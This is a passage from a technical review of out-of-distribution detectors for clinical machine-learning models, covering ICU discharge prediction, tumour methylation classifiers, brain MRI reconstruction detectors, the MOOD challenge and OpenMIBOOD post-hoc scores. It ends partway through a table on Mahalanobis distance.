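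The detectors were meant to protect a model that predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die within seven days, which happened to 4.9% of the patients in the data. Doctors would use the model when already considering a discharge, so its training data come from each patient's last day in the unit.

### Uncertainty estimates that miss unfamiliar patients

A simpler check would use the predictive model's own uncertainty. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) had already tried this in *Trust Issues*, with models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Their records came from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III database) and from hospitals across the United States (eICU). They took uncertainty estimates from single networks, from ensembles and from Bayesian networks, which have a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set.

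In each test they left one group of patients, such as people with epilepsy or emergency admissions, out of the training data and checked whether uncertainty was higher for that group. On the Boston records, every method failed for every group except newborns. They also corrupted records by multiplying one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more confident as the value became more extreme, and the AUROC fell far below 0.5.

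Ulmer and colleagues explain this by how a classifier works. It draws a boundary between patients likely to live and patients likely to die, and its confidence stays high far from that boundary, even where there are no training patients. The members of an ensemble draw slightly different boundaries but still make similar predictions for a patient who is far from all of them. Two simple models of the data itself detected the corrupted values, though they too did poorly at detecting most of the patient groups. Zadorozhny and colleagues therefore tested only detectors that model the patient data and ignored the predictive model's confidence.

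### Turning exclusion criteria into tests

Developers need records of unsuitable patients to test a detector. They usually have some already, because every clinical dataset excludes some patients, and those patients' records often still exist. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest using them to build three kinds of test group: patients excluded for a fixed characteristic such as age, patients excluded for a changeable state such as current treatment, and patients with a new or rare disease. If too few excluded records exist, developers can withhold a group from the training data and train a new detector on the rest.

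The Amsterdam data covered 15,753 patients and 58,142 patient-days. From 5,269 available features the researchers selected 56, of which 49 were numerical. Their test groups included:

- patients who were still some days away from discharge;
- patients on a ventilator, or on a machine that continuously filters the blood when the kidneys fail;
- patients who had received norepinephrine (774 cases) or enoximone (57), drugs that support the circulation;
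- patients who moved to another hospital (701) or died in the unit (10);
- patients with confirmed (130) or suspected (140) COVID-19.

A simple rule in the software could exclude patients receiving norepinephrine, so a hospital does not need a flow to find them. The known groups stand in for unusual patients whom nobody has thought to exclude. The test is fair only if the detector does not receive the answer as an input. None of the features directly indicated that a patient was on a ventilator, but tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) and the share of oxygen in the inhaled air came close to doing so.

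### Six detectors

- An autoencoder compresses each record to 20 numbers and rebuilds it, and the reconstruction error is the score.
- A variational autoencoder does the same with a code of 10 numbers that it treats as uncertain.
- Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) fits one Gaussian cloud that stretches mainly along 19 directions, and flags low densities.
- The flow, a masked autoregressive flow, models each measurement given the ones before it, and also flags low densities.
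- The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around a patient with how crowded they are around the patient's five nearest neighbours.
- Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) combines a network that roughly preserves the distances between patients with a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data.

The flow was already near-perfect for patients four to five days from discharge. Every detector except DUE gave higher AUROCs the further patients were from going home, as it should. On patients receiving the circulation-supporting drugs, the flow reached 0.97 to 0.98. It exceeded 0.90 for confirmed and suspected COVID-19, while the two autoencoders and PPCA exceeded 0.70 for confirmed cases. The flow did poorly only on patients who died in the unit and had an autopsy. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that the flow was poorly suited to that test's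 larger set of features, more than half of them categorical. But the group had only four patients, so one unusual patient could change the result considerably.

The COVID-19 test comes closest to the real purpose of a detector, since nobody could have written a rule for this disease in advance. Its weakness is that the patients' records came through a separate collection, the Dutch Data Warehouse, even though the patients were from the same intensive care unit, so differences in record-keeping may have made them easier to detect. Such differences can be very easy to pick up. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) trained the same type of flow on eICU and tested it on patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database, and the flow separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000.

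### Which measurements caused the flag

A doctor who sees a flag will want to know what is unusual about the patient. Zadorozhny and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a patient's score among the measurements. Roughly, it starts from the score of a typical patient, substitutes the real patient's values one at a time, and records how much each substitution changes the score. The change depends on which values are already in place, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

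φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of measurements, S runs over all sets of measurements that leave out measurement i, and v(S) is the score when only the measurements in S have the patient's own values.

In an invented case with two measurements, a typical patient scores 10. Substituting a particular patient's lactate alone gives 14, substituting the heart rate alone gives 11, and substituting both gives 19. Lactate adds 4 if it is substituted first and 8 if second, so its share is the average, 6. Heart rate adds 1 or 5, so its share is 3. The shares add up to 9, the whole difference between this patient's score and the typical one.

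Developers can use these shares to test a detector. In one test, they split the patients into two groups by a single feature, train the detector on one group and check that SHAP ranks that feature highly for patients in the other. In another, clinicians review the highest-scoring patients and judge whether the measurements behind the flags make medical sense. Related measurements make the shares harder to interpret. The Amsterdam features include creatinine, urea and the ratio between them, so for a patient with failing kidneys, SHAP may split the credit among the three and make each look unimportant.

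Explanations are also slow, because SHAP has to sample from the 2⁵⁶ possible combinations of 56 measurements and run the detector again for each sample. Zadorozhny and colleagues report that the autoencoder and PPCA scored patients and explained the scores almost 30 times faster than the other detectors, but their timings vary more than that. An explanation took under 2 seconds with those two, 24 seconds with the flow and 68 seconds with the local outlier factor, a difference of about 14 to 39 times. The flow took less than a tenth of a second to compute a score without an explanation. These delays would hardly matter for a decision about discharge.

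### Why the flow worked here

Zadorozhny and colleagues suspect that the correlations between neighbouring pixels make flows more likely to fail on images than on tabular data, but they did not test this.

In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) have since supplied broader evidence by running a simple flow on 47 public data tables. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, higher than that of any of 13 rival detectors, and it scored below 0.5 on only one table. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 photographs vary in only about 11 independent ways, or 0.4% of their 3,072 values. For the tables listed in the paper, the share ranges from about 39% to 81%.

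Fewer dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. When Kim and colleagues reduced pictures of faces from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.121 to 0.471, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

The direction of the test may matter as much. Kim and colleagues start from an identity for the average log-likelihood of suitable cases (P) minus that of unsuitable cases (Q) under a model P_θ:

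difference = D(Q‖P_θ) − D(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, a measure of how varied a collection is, and D measures how badly the model fits a collection. For a well-trained model, D(P‖P_θ) is close to zero, and D(Q‖P_θ) cannot be negative, so the unsuitable cases can have a higher average likelihood than the suitable ones only if they are less varied, as house numbers are less varied than photographs.

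The suitable patients in Amsterdam were mostly recovering, and their measurements probably lay in a fairly narrow range. Patients on norepinephrine or a ventilator are likely to vary more. If so, the Amsterdam tests resemble training a flow on house numbers and testing it on photographs, where the problem doesn't arise. This is conjecture, but researchers could check it by training a flow on the sickest patients and scoring those about to go home.

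Results on other intensive care data show that using a table of measurements does not guarantee that anomaly detection will work. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also split each database by patient characteristics to create near-OOD groups.

| Patients in the training data | Unfamiliar patients | AUROC of the flow |
|---|---|---|
| eICU, Caucasian | other ethnicities | 0.611 |
| eICU, over 70 | younger adults | 0.497 |
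| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | younger adults | 0.516 |
| MIMIC-IV, first admitted to cardiovascular intensive care | first admitted to other units | 0.318 |

In the bottom row, the flow assigned a higher likelihood to a patient from another unit than to a cardiovascular patient about two times in three. This is the same reversal as with photographs and house numbers. A variational autoencoder scored 0.797 on the same patients. Almost every detector in the benchmark performed close to chance on the age groups. The good Amsterdam results therefore probably depend a lot on the choice of test groups, since a patient who needs a ventilator differs far more from one ready for the ward than a 65-year-old does from a 75-year-old.

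### Unusual patients and wrong predictions

These AUROCs measure how well a detector recognises members of a group, not whether the predictive model is wrong about them. This hardly matters for patients who are far from discharge, because a forecast of what will happen after discharge means little until someone is considering discharging them. But the prediction for a patient with an unfamiliar disease might still be right, so the distinction matters a great deal there.

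When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of the training data, the uncertainty estimates barely distinguished these patients from others, and the models predicted their deaths with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. Those patients would have received poor predictions without a warning. Yet models trained on one of the two American databases predicted death well in the other, even though the records differed enough for a simple density model to tell them apart. A detector that flagged every patient from the other database would have discarded many good predictions.

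A detector can also flag patients merely because few others are like them. Even a perfectly fitted density is low for a small group, because a group that makes up 1% of the training data contributes only a hundredth of its own density to the total. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a detector may flag such patients by mistake even though they are an essential part of the data. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients were readmitted or died, and these are the patients the model is meant to find. Fitting a separate density to each outcome would not help, because choosing the right density would require knowing the patient's outcome in advance. Zadorozhny and colleagues know of no direct solution apart from collecting enough data, and advise developers to monitor the scores of under-represented classes.

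A detector can have a high overall specificity and still flag every suitable patient in a small group. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 suitable patients, including all 200 with an uncommon condition. Its specificity is 95% overall and about 97% for the other patients, but zero for patients with that condition, who would never get a prediction.

### Tumours outside the reference collection

Kim and colleagues name genomic data as an exception to their finding, because such tables can have very many columns and strong correlations between them. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (Alom, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes work with this kind of data at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis. The data measure DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks that differs between types of tumour. Laboratories measure the marks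 at hundreds of thousands of sites, and a classifier uses the pattern to identify the tumour. If the tumour's type is missing from the reference collection, the classifier may still confidently assign it to one of the types in the collection.

Alom and colleagues trained a neural network to classify tumours. Instead of fitting a density to the raw measurements, they took 500 values from one of the network's internal layers and summarised each class by the main direction in which its training samples lie. The check flags a new sample if its 500 values line up with none of these directions. They trained on 65 classes of sarcoma (tumours of bone and soft tissue) and tested on brain tumours, then trained on 91 classes of brain tumour and tested on sarcomas. FPR95 here appears to mean the share of familiar samples that the check wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

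| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcomas | Brain tumours | Direction per class | 0.976 | 6.9% |
| Sarcomas | Brain tumours | Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.974 | 7.8% |
| Brain tumours | Sarcomas | Direction per class | 0.957 | 13.4% |
| Brain tumours | Sarcomas | Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.951 | 20.9% |

The new method's lead over nearest neighbours is small when sarcomas are the familiar class. Its lead over the Mahalanobis distance is uncertain because the paper reports two AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance on the same test, 0.607 in the text and 0.910 in a table.

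The laboratories had also used different measuring arrays for the two collections, so a detector might have been telling the arrays apart rather than the tumours. Six tumour types occur in both collections, which makes it possible to check this. Brain-collection samples of these types scored low on the sarcoma detector, as they should, although somewhat higher than the sarcomas used in training. The difference in arrays therefore explains at most part of the result.

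With sarcomas as the familiar class, selecting 50,000 of the 408,000 measured sites raised the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.975. Alom and colleagues attribute the lower score to noise from uninformative sites. This fits the idea that choosing 56 of 5,269 features helped the flow in Amsterdam, although neither study tested a flow with and without the selection.

Alom and colleagues also tested the sarcoma detector on 33 clinical samples that a deployed classifier had got wrong because its training data didn't include those tumour types. The classifier's confidence was above 0.9 for 14 of them. The detector separated these samples from familiar sarcomas with an AUROC of 0.973 for the 27 measured on one array and 0.980 for the 6 measured on a newer one. This test is closer than the Amsterdam ones to a test of detecting failures, but it covers only errors caused by unfamiliar tumours.

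### From the study to the ward

Hospitals already use methylation classifiers, but according to Alom and colleagues, there is no established way to detect out-of-distribution samples when using them. Their own detector still needs a larger prospective trial.

Pacmed, the Amsterdam company where two of the detector study's researchers worked, developed the readmission model with Amsterdam UMC into hospital software called Pacmed Critical. I amsterdam's *Amsterdam's OLVG Hospital adopts AI decision support for safer ICU discharges* reports that Amsterdam UMC first used the software in a research setting. ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) dates its introduction in Santeon, a group of seven Dutch teaching hospitals, to 2023.

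Researchers also registered a before-and-after pilot with 1,500 participants to test whether the software changes doctors' discharge decisions. The registry entry, in Veeva's *Evaluation of clinical implementation of machine learning based decision support*, lists OOD detection as something to improve during the pilot, so that the software can recognise patients who differ too much from those in its development data. There appear to be no published results from the pilot and no public report of a detector running in the software, so it is not known how many flags intensive care doctors would receive or how many would be right.

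## Reconstructing brain scans to find what does not belong

The autoencoders in the Amsterdam study scored a patient by how badly they rebuilt the patient's record. MRI detectors use the same method, mostly on brain scans. Reconstruction has a practical advantage over a likelihood score because the difference between a scan and its rebuilt version is a picture, so a radiologist can see where the detector found something odd.

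### From a scan to a score

Developers train a generative model on scans of healthy brains only. For a new scan x, the model produces x̂, the nearest version of that brain that resembles its training data. Software then subtracts one from the other at every voxel i:

rᵢ = |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

If the patient has a tumour and the model has replaced it with healthy tissue, this difference map is bright at the tumour and dark elsewhere. Many brain studies apply a threshold to each voxel and use the Dice score to compare the resulting outline with an expert's. An input check needs a single number for the whole scan. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, give two ways to get one, the largest difference and the average difference:

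S_max = maxᵢ rᵢ  and  S_mean = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

The average and maximum reconstruction error each have a weakness. Suppose a slice has 128 by 128 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the model is off by 0.02 on healthy tissue. A lesion of 100 pixels with an error of 0.5 raises the average from 0.020 to only 0.023. A slightly noisier scanner that raises the error everywhere to 0.03 would produce a higher average than the lesion does. The lesion raises the maximum from 0.02 to 0.5, but a single faulty pixel could do the same.

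Developers therefore clean the map before they score it. The procedure in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) trims the edge of the brain, where the folds are hard to model, then smooths the map and discards clusters of fewer than 8 voxels. For multiple sclerosis, it also keeps only the places where the scan is brighter than its reconstruction, because these lesions are bright on the type of MRI used. These steps remove false alarms by assuming that the anomaly lies away from the edge, is bright and is not tiny. Those assumptions are sensible for a known disease, but they aren't justified when the check is meant to catch unforeseen inputs.

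### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

An autoencoder reconstructs a scan x as x̂ = G(E(x)), where the encoder E compresses the scan into a short code and the decoder G rebuilds the scan from it. Training minimises the difference between x and x̂ on healthy scans. The code is meant to have room only for what healthy brains have in common, so that the reconstruction leaves out any tumour.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, introduced AnoGAN, to their knowledge the first anomaly detector built on a GAN. A generator trained on healthy images produces healthy-looking ones, but it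 offers no direct way to find the z that matches a particular patient. AnoGAN searches for it. It starts from a random z, generates an image, compares it with the scan and adjusts z to reduce the mismatch, over and over. The mismatch that remains at the end is the anomaly score:

A(x) = (1 − λ) Σ|x − G(z)| + λ Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))|

The first sum compares pixels. The second compares f, the values at an internal layer of the discriminator, and keeps the generated image similar to real tissue. The weight λ balances the two.

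Schlegl and colleagues first tested AnoGAN on images of the retina. They trained it on a million small patches from 270 healthy optical coherence tomography scans, which use light to image the retina in cross-section, and tested it on patches from 10 healthy cases and 10 with fluid in the retina. It detected the fluid, and also bright spots that nobody had annotated. Its main drawback is that it is slow, because every new image needs its own search. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) describes a 2019 successor, f-AnoGAN, in which developers train the GAN first and then an encoder that finds z in one step.

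A diffusion model needs no short code. The noise that the detector adds turns the scan into

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t sets how much of the scan survives. At 0.9 the scan keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while at 0.1 the two figures are almost exactly reversed. Because the model has learned only healthy brains, it should fill in whatever the noise hid with healthy tissue.

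### Copied lesions and altered brains

All of these methods depend on how much information from the scan reaches the reconstruction. With a long code or light noise, enough of the tumour remains for the model to redraw it, and the difference map stays dark where it should be bright. A short code or heavy noise removes the tumour, but also removes details of the patient's anatomy. The model then draws plausible folds in slightly the wrong places, and each shows up as an anomaly.

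Tuning a detector can only reduce one of these errors by increasing the other. Noise heavy enough to hide a large tumour will also hide a healthy structure of the same size. *MIRTO* (Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, 2026) lists half a dozen diffusion methods, each designed to avoid this problem in a different way.

To measure the consequences, Bercea and colleagues trained a range of models on healthy T1-weighted scans (a standard type of brain MRI) and tested them on single slices containing 171 pathologies of 13 kinds, and on scans of stroke patients. A pathology counted as detected if the model flagged at least 10% of the pixels in a box that an expert had drawn around it. The F1 score penalises flagging healthy tissue as well as missing pathologies.

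| Model | Detected, of 171 | F1 | Dice, small strokes | Dice, large strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 25 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Variational autoencoder | 90 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| f-AnoGAN | 99 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, ordinary noise | 114 | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.23 |
| Diffusion, patchy (simplex) noise | 133 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 0.52 |
| PHANES (masks suspicious areas) | 157 | 0.39 | 0.055 | 0.54 |
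| AutoDDPM (diffusion with masking) | 159 | 0.42 | 0.086 | 0.38 |

The plain autoencoder copied its inputs faithfully and missed all 26 masses. The variational autoencoder removed more of the pathology but produced blurred brain images. The two best methods partly avoid this trade-off by first locating the areas likely to be abnormal and then replacing only those.

The count of 159 out of 171 is high, but an F1 of 0.42 means that many of those detections came with a good deal of wrongly flagged tissue. Bercea and colleagues chose the threshold on the test scans themselves, so the Dice scores are the best that any threshold could have achieved. Even so, no method reached a Dice score of 0.09 on small strokes.

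### When brightness does the work

Even if a model restores a brain perfectly, the method could still fail, because subtraction measures contrast, which is a poor substitute for abnormality in many diseases. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.5. A tumour at 0.9 leaves a difference of 0.4, but a faint lesion at 0.55 leaves only 0.05. If the model also draws the border between tissue and bright fluid one pixel out of place, that harmless error produces a difference of 0.4 too.

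Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, consider the choice of difference measure as critical as the reconstruction, and note that nobody has designed one specifically for brain MRI. *BrainNorm* (2026) proposes comparing learned representations of the scans instead of voxels, arguing that voxel differences mix brain shrinkage with imaging noise. That may help with noise, but a representation can leave out whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar disease.

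In 2021, Meissen and colleagues tested how much learned models add by comparing them with thresholding, which here meant marking the brightest voxels as abnormal. They used FLAIR, a type of MRI that darkens fluid and makes many lesions stand out. Thresholding beat several trained detectors on tumours and multiple sclerosis. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) also tested thresholding on BraTS2021, a large public set of tumour scans, where it had the second-best Dice score in the comparison, ahead of methods based on diffusion models.

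This result is damaging because a threshold uses no knowledge of healthy anatomy. It also exposes a weakness in the test sets, most of which consist of diseases that appear bright on scans. A threshold could not detect that a normal structure was missing or that the fluid-filled ventricles were too large.

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee trained four newer detectors on healthy T2-weighted scans and tested them on 312 patients with gliomas, a common kind of brain tumour. REFLECT had the highest AUROC for telling tumour voxels from the rest, 0.936, and a Dice score of 0.548. It compresses a scan into a code and shifts the code towards the healthy range in a single step, which it learns from healthy scans and artificially damaged copies of them.

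The same study shows that a single score per image can be misleading. At one point the software read a diffusion model's stored difference maps with their axes in the wrong order, so the highlighted areas no longer lay over the tumours. The AUROC for voxels fell from 0.873 to 0.583, as expected, but the AUROC for whole slices fell by only about 0.11. When the researchers deliberately flipped another detector's maps from front to back, its AUROC for slices rose by 0.18. A map can do well at slice level if it tracks how much brain the slice contains, wherever its bright spots are. Since an input check uses scores of this kind, a good AUROC for slices or scans is weak evidence that the detector has responded to the lesion at all.

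### Is the restored brain a healthy one?

Dice and AUROC measure how well a detector finds particular lesions. They do not directly measure whether it has learned healthy anatomy, which is supposed to let it detect diseases it has not been tested on. Bercea and colleagues proposed three measures of how well a detector has learned healthy anatomy.

- The restoration quality index takes healthy scans that the model has not seen and measures how similar the reconstructions look to the originals.
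- The anomaly-to-healthy index measures how far restoration moves a collection of diseased scans towards a healthy collection.
- The conservation and correction index rewards a model for leaving healthy regions alone and changing diseased ones.

The last of these captures the trade-off in one formula. If H is the similarity between the scan and its restored version in healthy regions, and A is the similarity in diseased regions, the index is the harmonic mean of H and H − A:

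index = 2 ÷ [1/H + 1/(H − A)]

A model that copies everything has H = A = 1, so H − A and the index are both zero. A model that blurs everything might have H = 0.6 and A = 0.3, which gives an index of 0.4. One that keeps healthy tissue (H = 0.95) and replaces the lesion (A = 0.35) scores 0.74.

High scores on the three measures together went with better detection across many kinds of disease. But among the five best models, those with higher anomaly-to-healthy scores did worse at outlining large strokes. Bercea and colleagues suggest that the annotations partly explain this. Experts often mark the whole affected region, including tissue that is still healthy, so the outline from a model that leaves this tissue alone overlaps less with theirs.

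They also asked 16 radiologists, 13 of them residents, to rate 180 images each: 30 real scans without pathology and 30 images from each of five models. Real scans scored only slightly higher for realism than the models' images, although the three experienced radiologists distinguished the two more clearly. The radiologists often mistook AutoDDPM's images for real scans.

The radiologists saw the restored brains without the original scans, so they could judge whether a brain looked healthy but not whether it was this patient's brain. A model that returned a flawless image of somebody else's brain for every scan would do well in such a test and be useless for subtraction. The conservation index does compare each restoration with its original. But no scan shows how the diseased region would have looked without the disease, so nobody can measure whether the replacement there is correct.

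### The MOOD challenge

The Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge (MOOD) comes closer to the conditions an input check would face, since the teams do not know which anomalies to expect. According to *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023), the organisers supply 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans for training. They keep the test set confidential so that nobody can fit a method to it. It contains normal scans and scans with natural or artificial anomalies. Teams compete at scoring whole scans and at locating the anomalies.

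Simple methods did well here too. IHF, which compares histograms of brightness and uses no trained model, came second for whole scans in 2022. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) reports that IHF's developers then rebuilt the winning entry and ran it on their own benchmark, where its AUROC on CT scans was only 0.56, close to guessing. They attribute the drop to MOOD's reliance on artificial anomalies made by known transformations. They had an interest in the outcome, but it is what one would expect if no detector works against every kind of anomaly.

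*Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes an entry that used the two approaches in sequence. A sphere of uniform brightness inside a scan, like those in the organisers' practice examples, produces a spike in the histogram. The entry looks for such spikes first and passes only the remaining scans to a diffusion model. This design is also sound for a hospital, because a test that needs little computation can remove the crude cases before a more demanding one runs.

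Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2025), in *Enhancing reconstruction-based out-of-distribution detection in brain MRI with model and metric ensembles*, examined how well a plain autoencoder could detect anomalies if the methods used with it were better chosen. They inserted artificial faults into brain scans and compared ways of measuring the difference between each scan and its reconstruction. Two measures consistently performed best on uniform circular anomalies: LPIPS, which compares images through the internal values of a network trained to recognise objects, and the contrast part of a standard index of structural similarity. Combining two trained models with these two measures gave a pixel-level area under the precision–recall curve of 0.66. This figure summarises what share of flagged pixels are truly anomalous as the threshold varies, and 1 would be perfect. In a more realistic set of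 faults, those affecting the whole image were easier to detect than local ones.

That is more useful for checking scan quality, since motion and noise usually affect the whole image, than for finding small lesions. Zimmerer's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning for Anomaly Detection in Medical Images*, evaluates the MOOD entries and also tests detectors on incidental findings in a population study. It concludes that such methods "are not yet dependable enough for real-world usage".

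### False alarms in healthy people

Frotscher and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with nearly 3,000 healthy people in the training set and more than 2,000 test scans. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, depending on the method and the disease. Unlike the researchers in many earlier studies, they set the threshold on separate scans before testing.

They then ran the detectors on scans of healthy people. Every detector flagged more tissue in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women, even though the training data included both sexes and ages from 6 to 89. False alarms also varied widely between collections from different scanners. More training data would probably not fix these problems, because when Frotscher and colleagues retrained the models on 3% of the scans, most performed almost as well as before, both at finding lesions and at avoiding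 false alarms.

An average false alarm rate also hides large differences between patients. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee set thresholds that should have produced an average of 20 cubic centimetres of wrongly flagged tissue per patient. Depending on the detector, the typical patient had between 3 and 10, but 16% to 30% of patients had more than 20, and the worst cases had hundreds. The ranking of the detectors was also unstable, with each of the three reconstruction methods coming first in at least a quarter of 2,592 defensible ways of calculating the Dice comparison. A hospital should therefore not choose a detector because it ranks first in a published table.

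### Normal for which model?

Nearly all of this work defines normal as healthy, which suits a tool meant to find disease. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*, for instance, describes a GAN that restores a CT scan to its closest normal version, so that software can move patients up the radiologist's worklist when the two differ greatly.

A detector that flags unhealthy brains is a poor check on a model that works with sick patients. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 scans to a model that grades gliomas. Of these, 980 show gliomas, 10 show abscesses and 10 show healthy brains that someone sent by mistake. A flawless detector of unhealthy brains flags all the gliomas along with the abscesses, so only 10 of its 990 flags are right. A detector that missed some of the gliomas would raise fewer false alarms. The flawless detector also passes the 10 healthy brains,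 for which the grading model has no correct answer.

For this safety check, "normal" has to mean the kinds of cases on which developers validated the medical model, with the same diseases, scanners, scanning protocols, ages and earlier treatments. Healthy volunteers seldom match on any of these. *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders* (2020) reports that MOOD's brain scans come only from young adults. A detector trained on them may well flag any 80-year-old's brain as abnormal, so it could flag most of the scans given to a dementia model.

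Training the reconstruction model on glioma patients solves this problem but creates another. The detector must now reproduce gliomas of any size and in any position, which would be a failure if the aim were to find disease, and still fail to reproduce an abscess. The gliomas in the 312 test scans ranged from 7 to 362 cubic centimetres, and a model flexible enough to reproduce all of them might reproduce an abscess just as well. The brain comparisons above do not test this, because their detectors were trained on healthy scans.

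In *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026) describe a check built around the patients a clinic actually treats. At Skåne University Hospital in Lund, software converts MRI scans of prostate cancer patients into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. In one case they present, the patient had a metal hip implant, which put the scan outside the software's intended use, and the artificial CT showed soft tissue in place of missing bone.

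Their detector learned from 384 prostate cancer patients scanned on the clinic's own protocol, so it treats a cancerous prostate as normal and a metal hip as an anomaly. It hides parts of the scan's compressed code, has a second network fill them in, and compares the result with the original. It also uses a likelihood score for the code. The AUROC was 0.97 for artificial faults such as motion and noise, and 0.95 for real anomalies, including hip implants, cropped images and scans of women with cervical cancer. A version trained on healthy brains reached 0.81 on brain pathologies.

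Kadhim and colleagues report that the check caught 90.9% of the real anomalies when the threshold was set to flag 5% of normal scans. But it missed all five patients with a gel spacer, which doctors inject to keep the rectum away from the radiation. Missing five of the 36 real anomalies would limit sensitivity to 86%, so the two results must be based on different counts or thresholds. A pocket of gel can resemble the normal variation in that part of the body, which makes the misses understandable.

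The study did not test whether flagged scans led to worse artificial CTs, or whether scans that passed led to good ones. Kadhim and colleagues point to an earlier prostate MRI study by Liu and colleagues (2022) that did find a link between a detector's scores and later results. That detector measured differences with a network trained to detect prostate cancer, and cancer detection was worse on scans the detector scored as more uncertain.

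## OpenMIBOOD: detectors designed for photographs tested on medical images

The prostate check in Lund needed a separate generative model. A hospital with a classifier may prefer to compute a suspicion score from what the classifier already produces. Such scores are called post-hoc because they don't require retraining the classifier. Researchers designed most of them for everyday photographs and compared them on OpenOOD, a benchmark of photographs.

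*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extended that benchmark to medicine and tested 24 post-hoc methods on it. The rankings from photographs did not hold for medical images, and several well-known scores did no better than guessing.

### Three classifiers and their unsuitable images

Gutbrod and colleagues trained three classifiers. The first sorts small crops of stained tumour tissue into dividing cells, non-dividing lookalikes and everything else. The second identifies the instrument in a video frame of gallbladder surgery, or detects that there is none. The third uses a brain MRI to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. The researchers then assembled 14 collections of images and graded each by how far it departs from the training data.

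| | Tumour tissue (MIDOG) | Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain MRI (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels, changed appearance | Same cancer, other scanners | Medium or heavy smoke | Another scanner; T2-weighted instead of T1-weighted scans |
| Near-OOD | Other cancers, some of them from dogs | Other instruments, including robotic ones in pigs | Strokes; gliomas; CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells in other stains | Bowel polyps; eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

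The grading involves some judgement. Under OpenOOD's rules, an image counts as merely changed in appearance if its correct label is still on the model's list. Hong and colleagues objected that this puts a low-contrast X-ray in the same group as a CT scan, although a classifier trained on X-rays may well cope with low contrast and is likely to do badly on CT. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore count brain CT as near-OOD, even though the scans show the same group of people with the same diagnoses. They based this on their expectation that the classifier would be unreliable on CT rather than on a measurement.

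### Four scores

A classifier turns an image into a list of features z, and its final layer uses these to compute one number per class, the logits f₁ to f_K. The scores below are all written so that a higher value means a more suspicious image.

- **Maximum softmax probability:** s = −maxₖ pₖ, where pₖ = exp(fₖ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)
- **Energy:** s = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/T), where T is a constant, often 1
- **Mahalanobis distance:** s = min over classes c of √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]
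- **Nearest-neighbour distance:** s = ‖ẑ − ẑ₍ₖ₎‖, where ẑ is z scaled to length 1 and ẑ₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same top probability, 0.665, as logits of 12, 11 and 10. The energy score also depends on their overall level, and is −2.4 for the first set and −12.4 for the second. An image that produces only weak evidence for every class should therefore have a high energy even if one class is clearly ahead.

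Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary (Euclidean) distance in how it treats features that vary together. Suppose that there are two features, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training images, and that their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an image with features (a, b) is then

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) ÷ 0.19.

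| Image | Features | Euclidean distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
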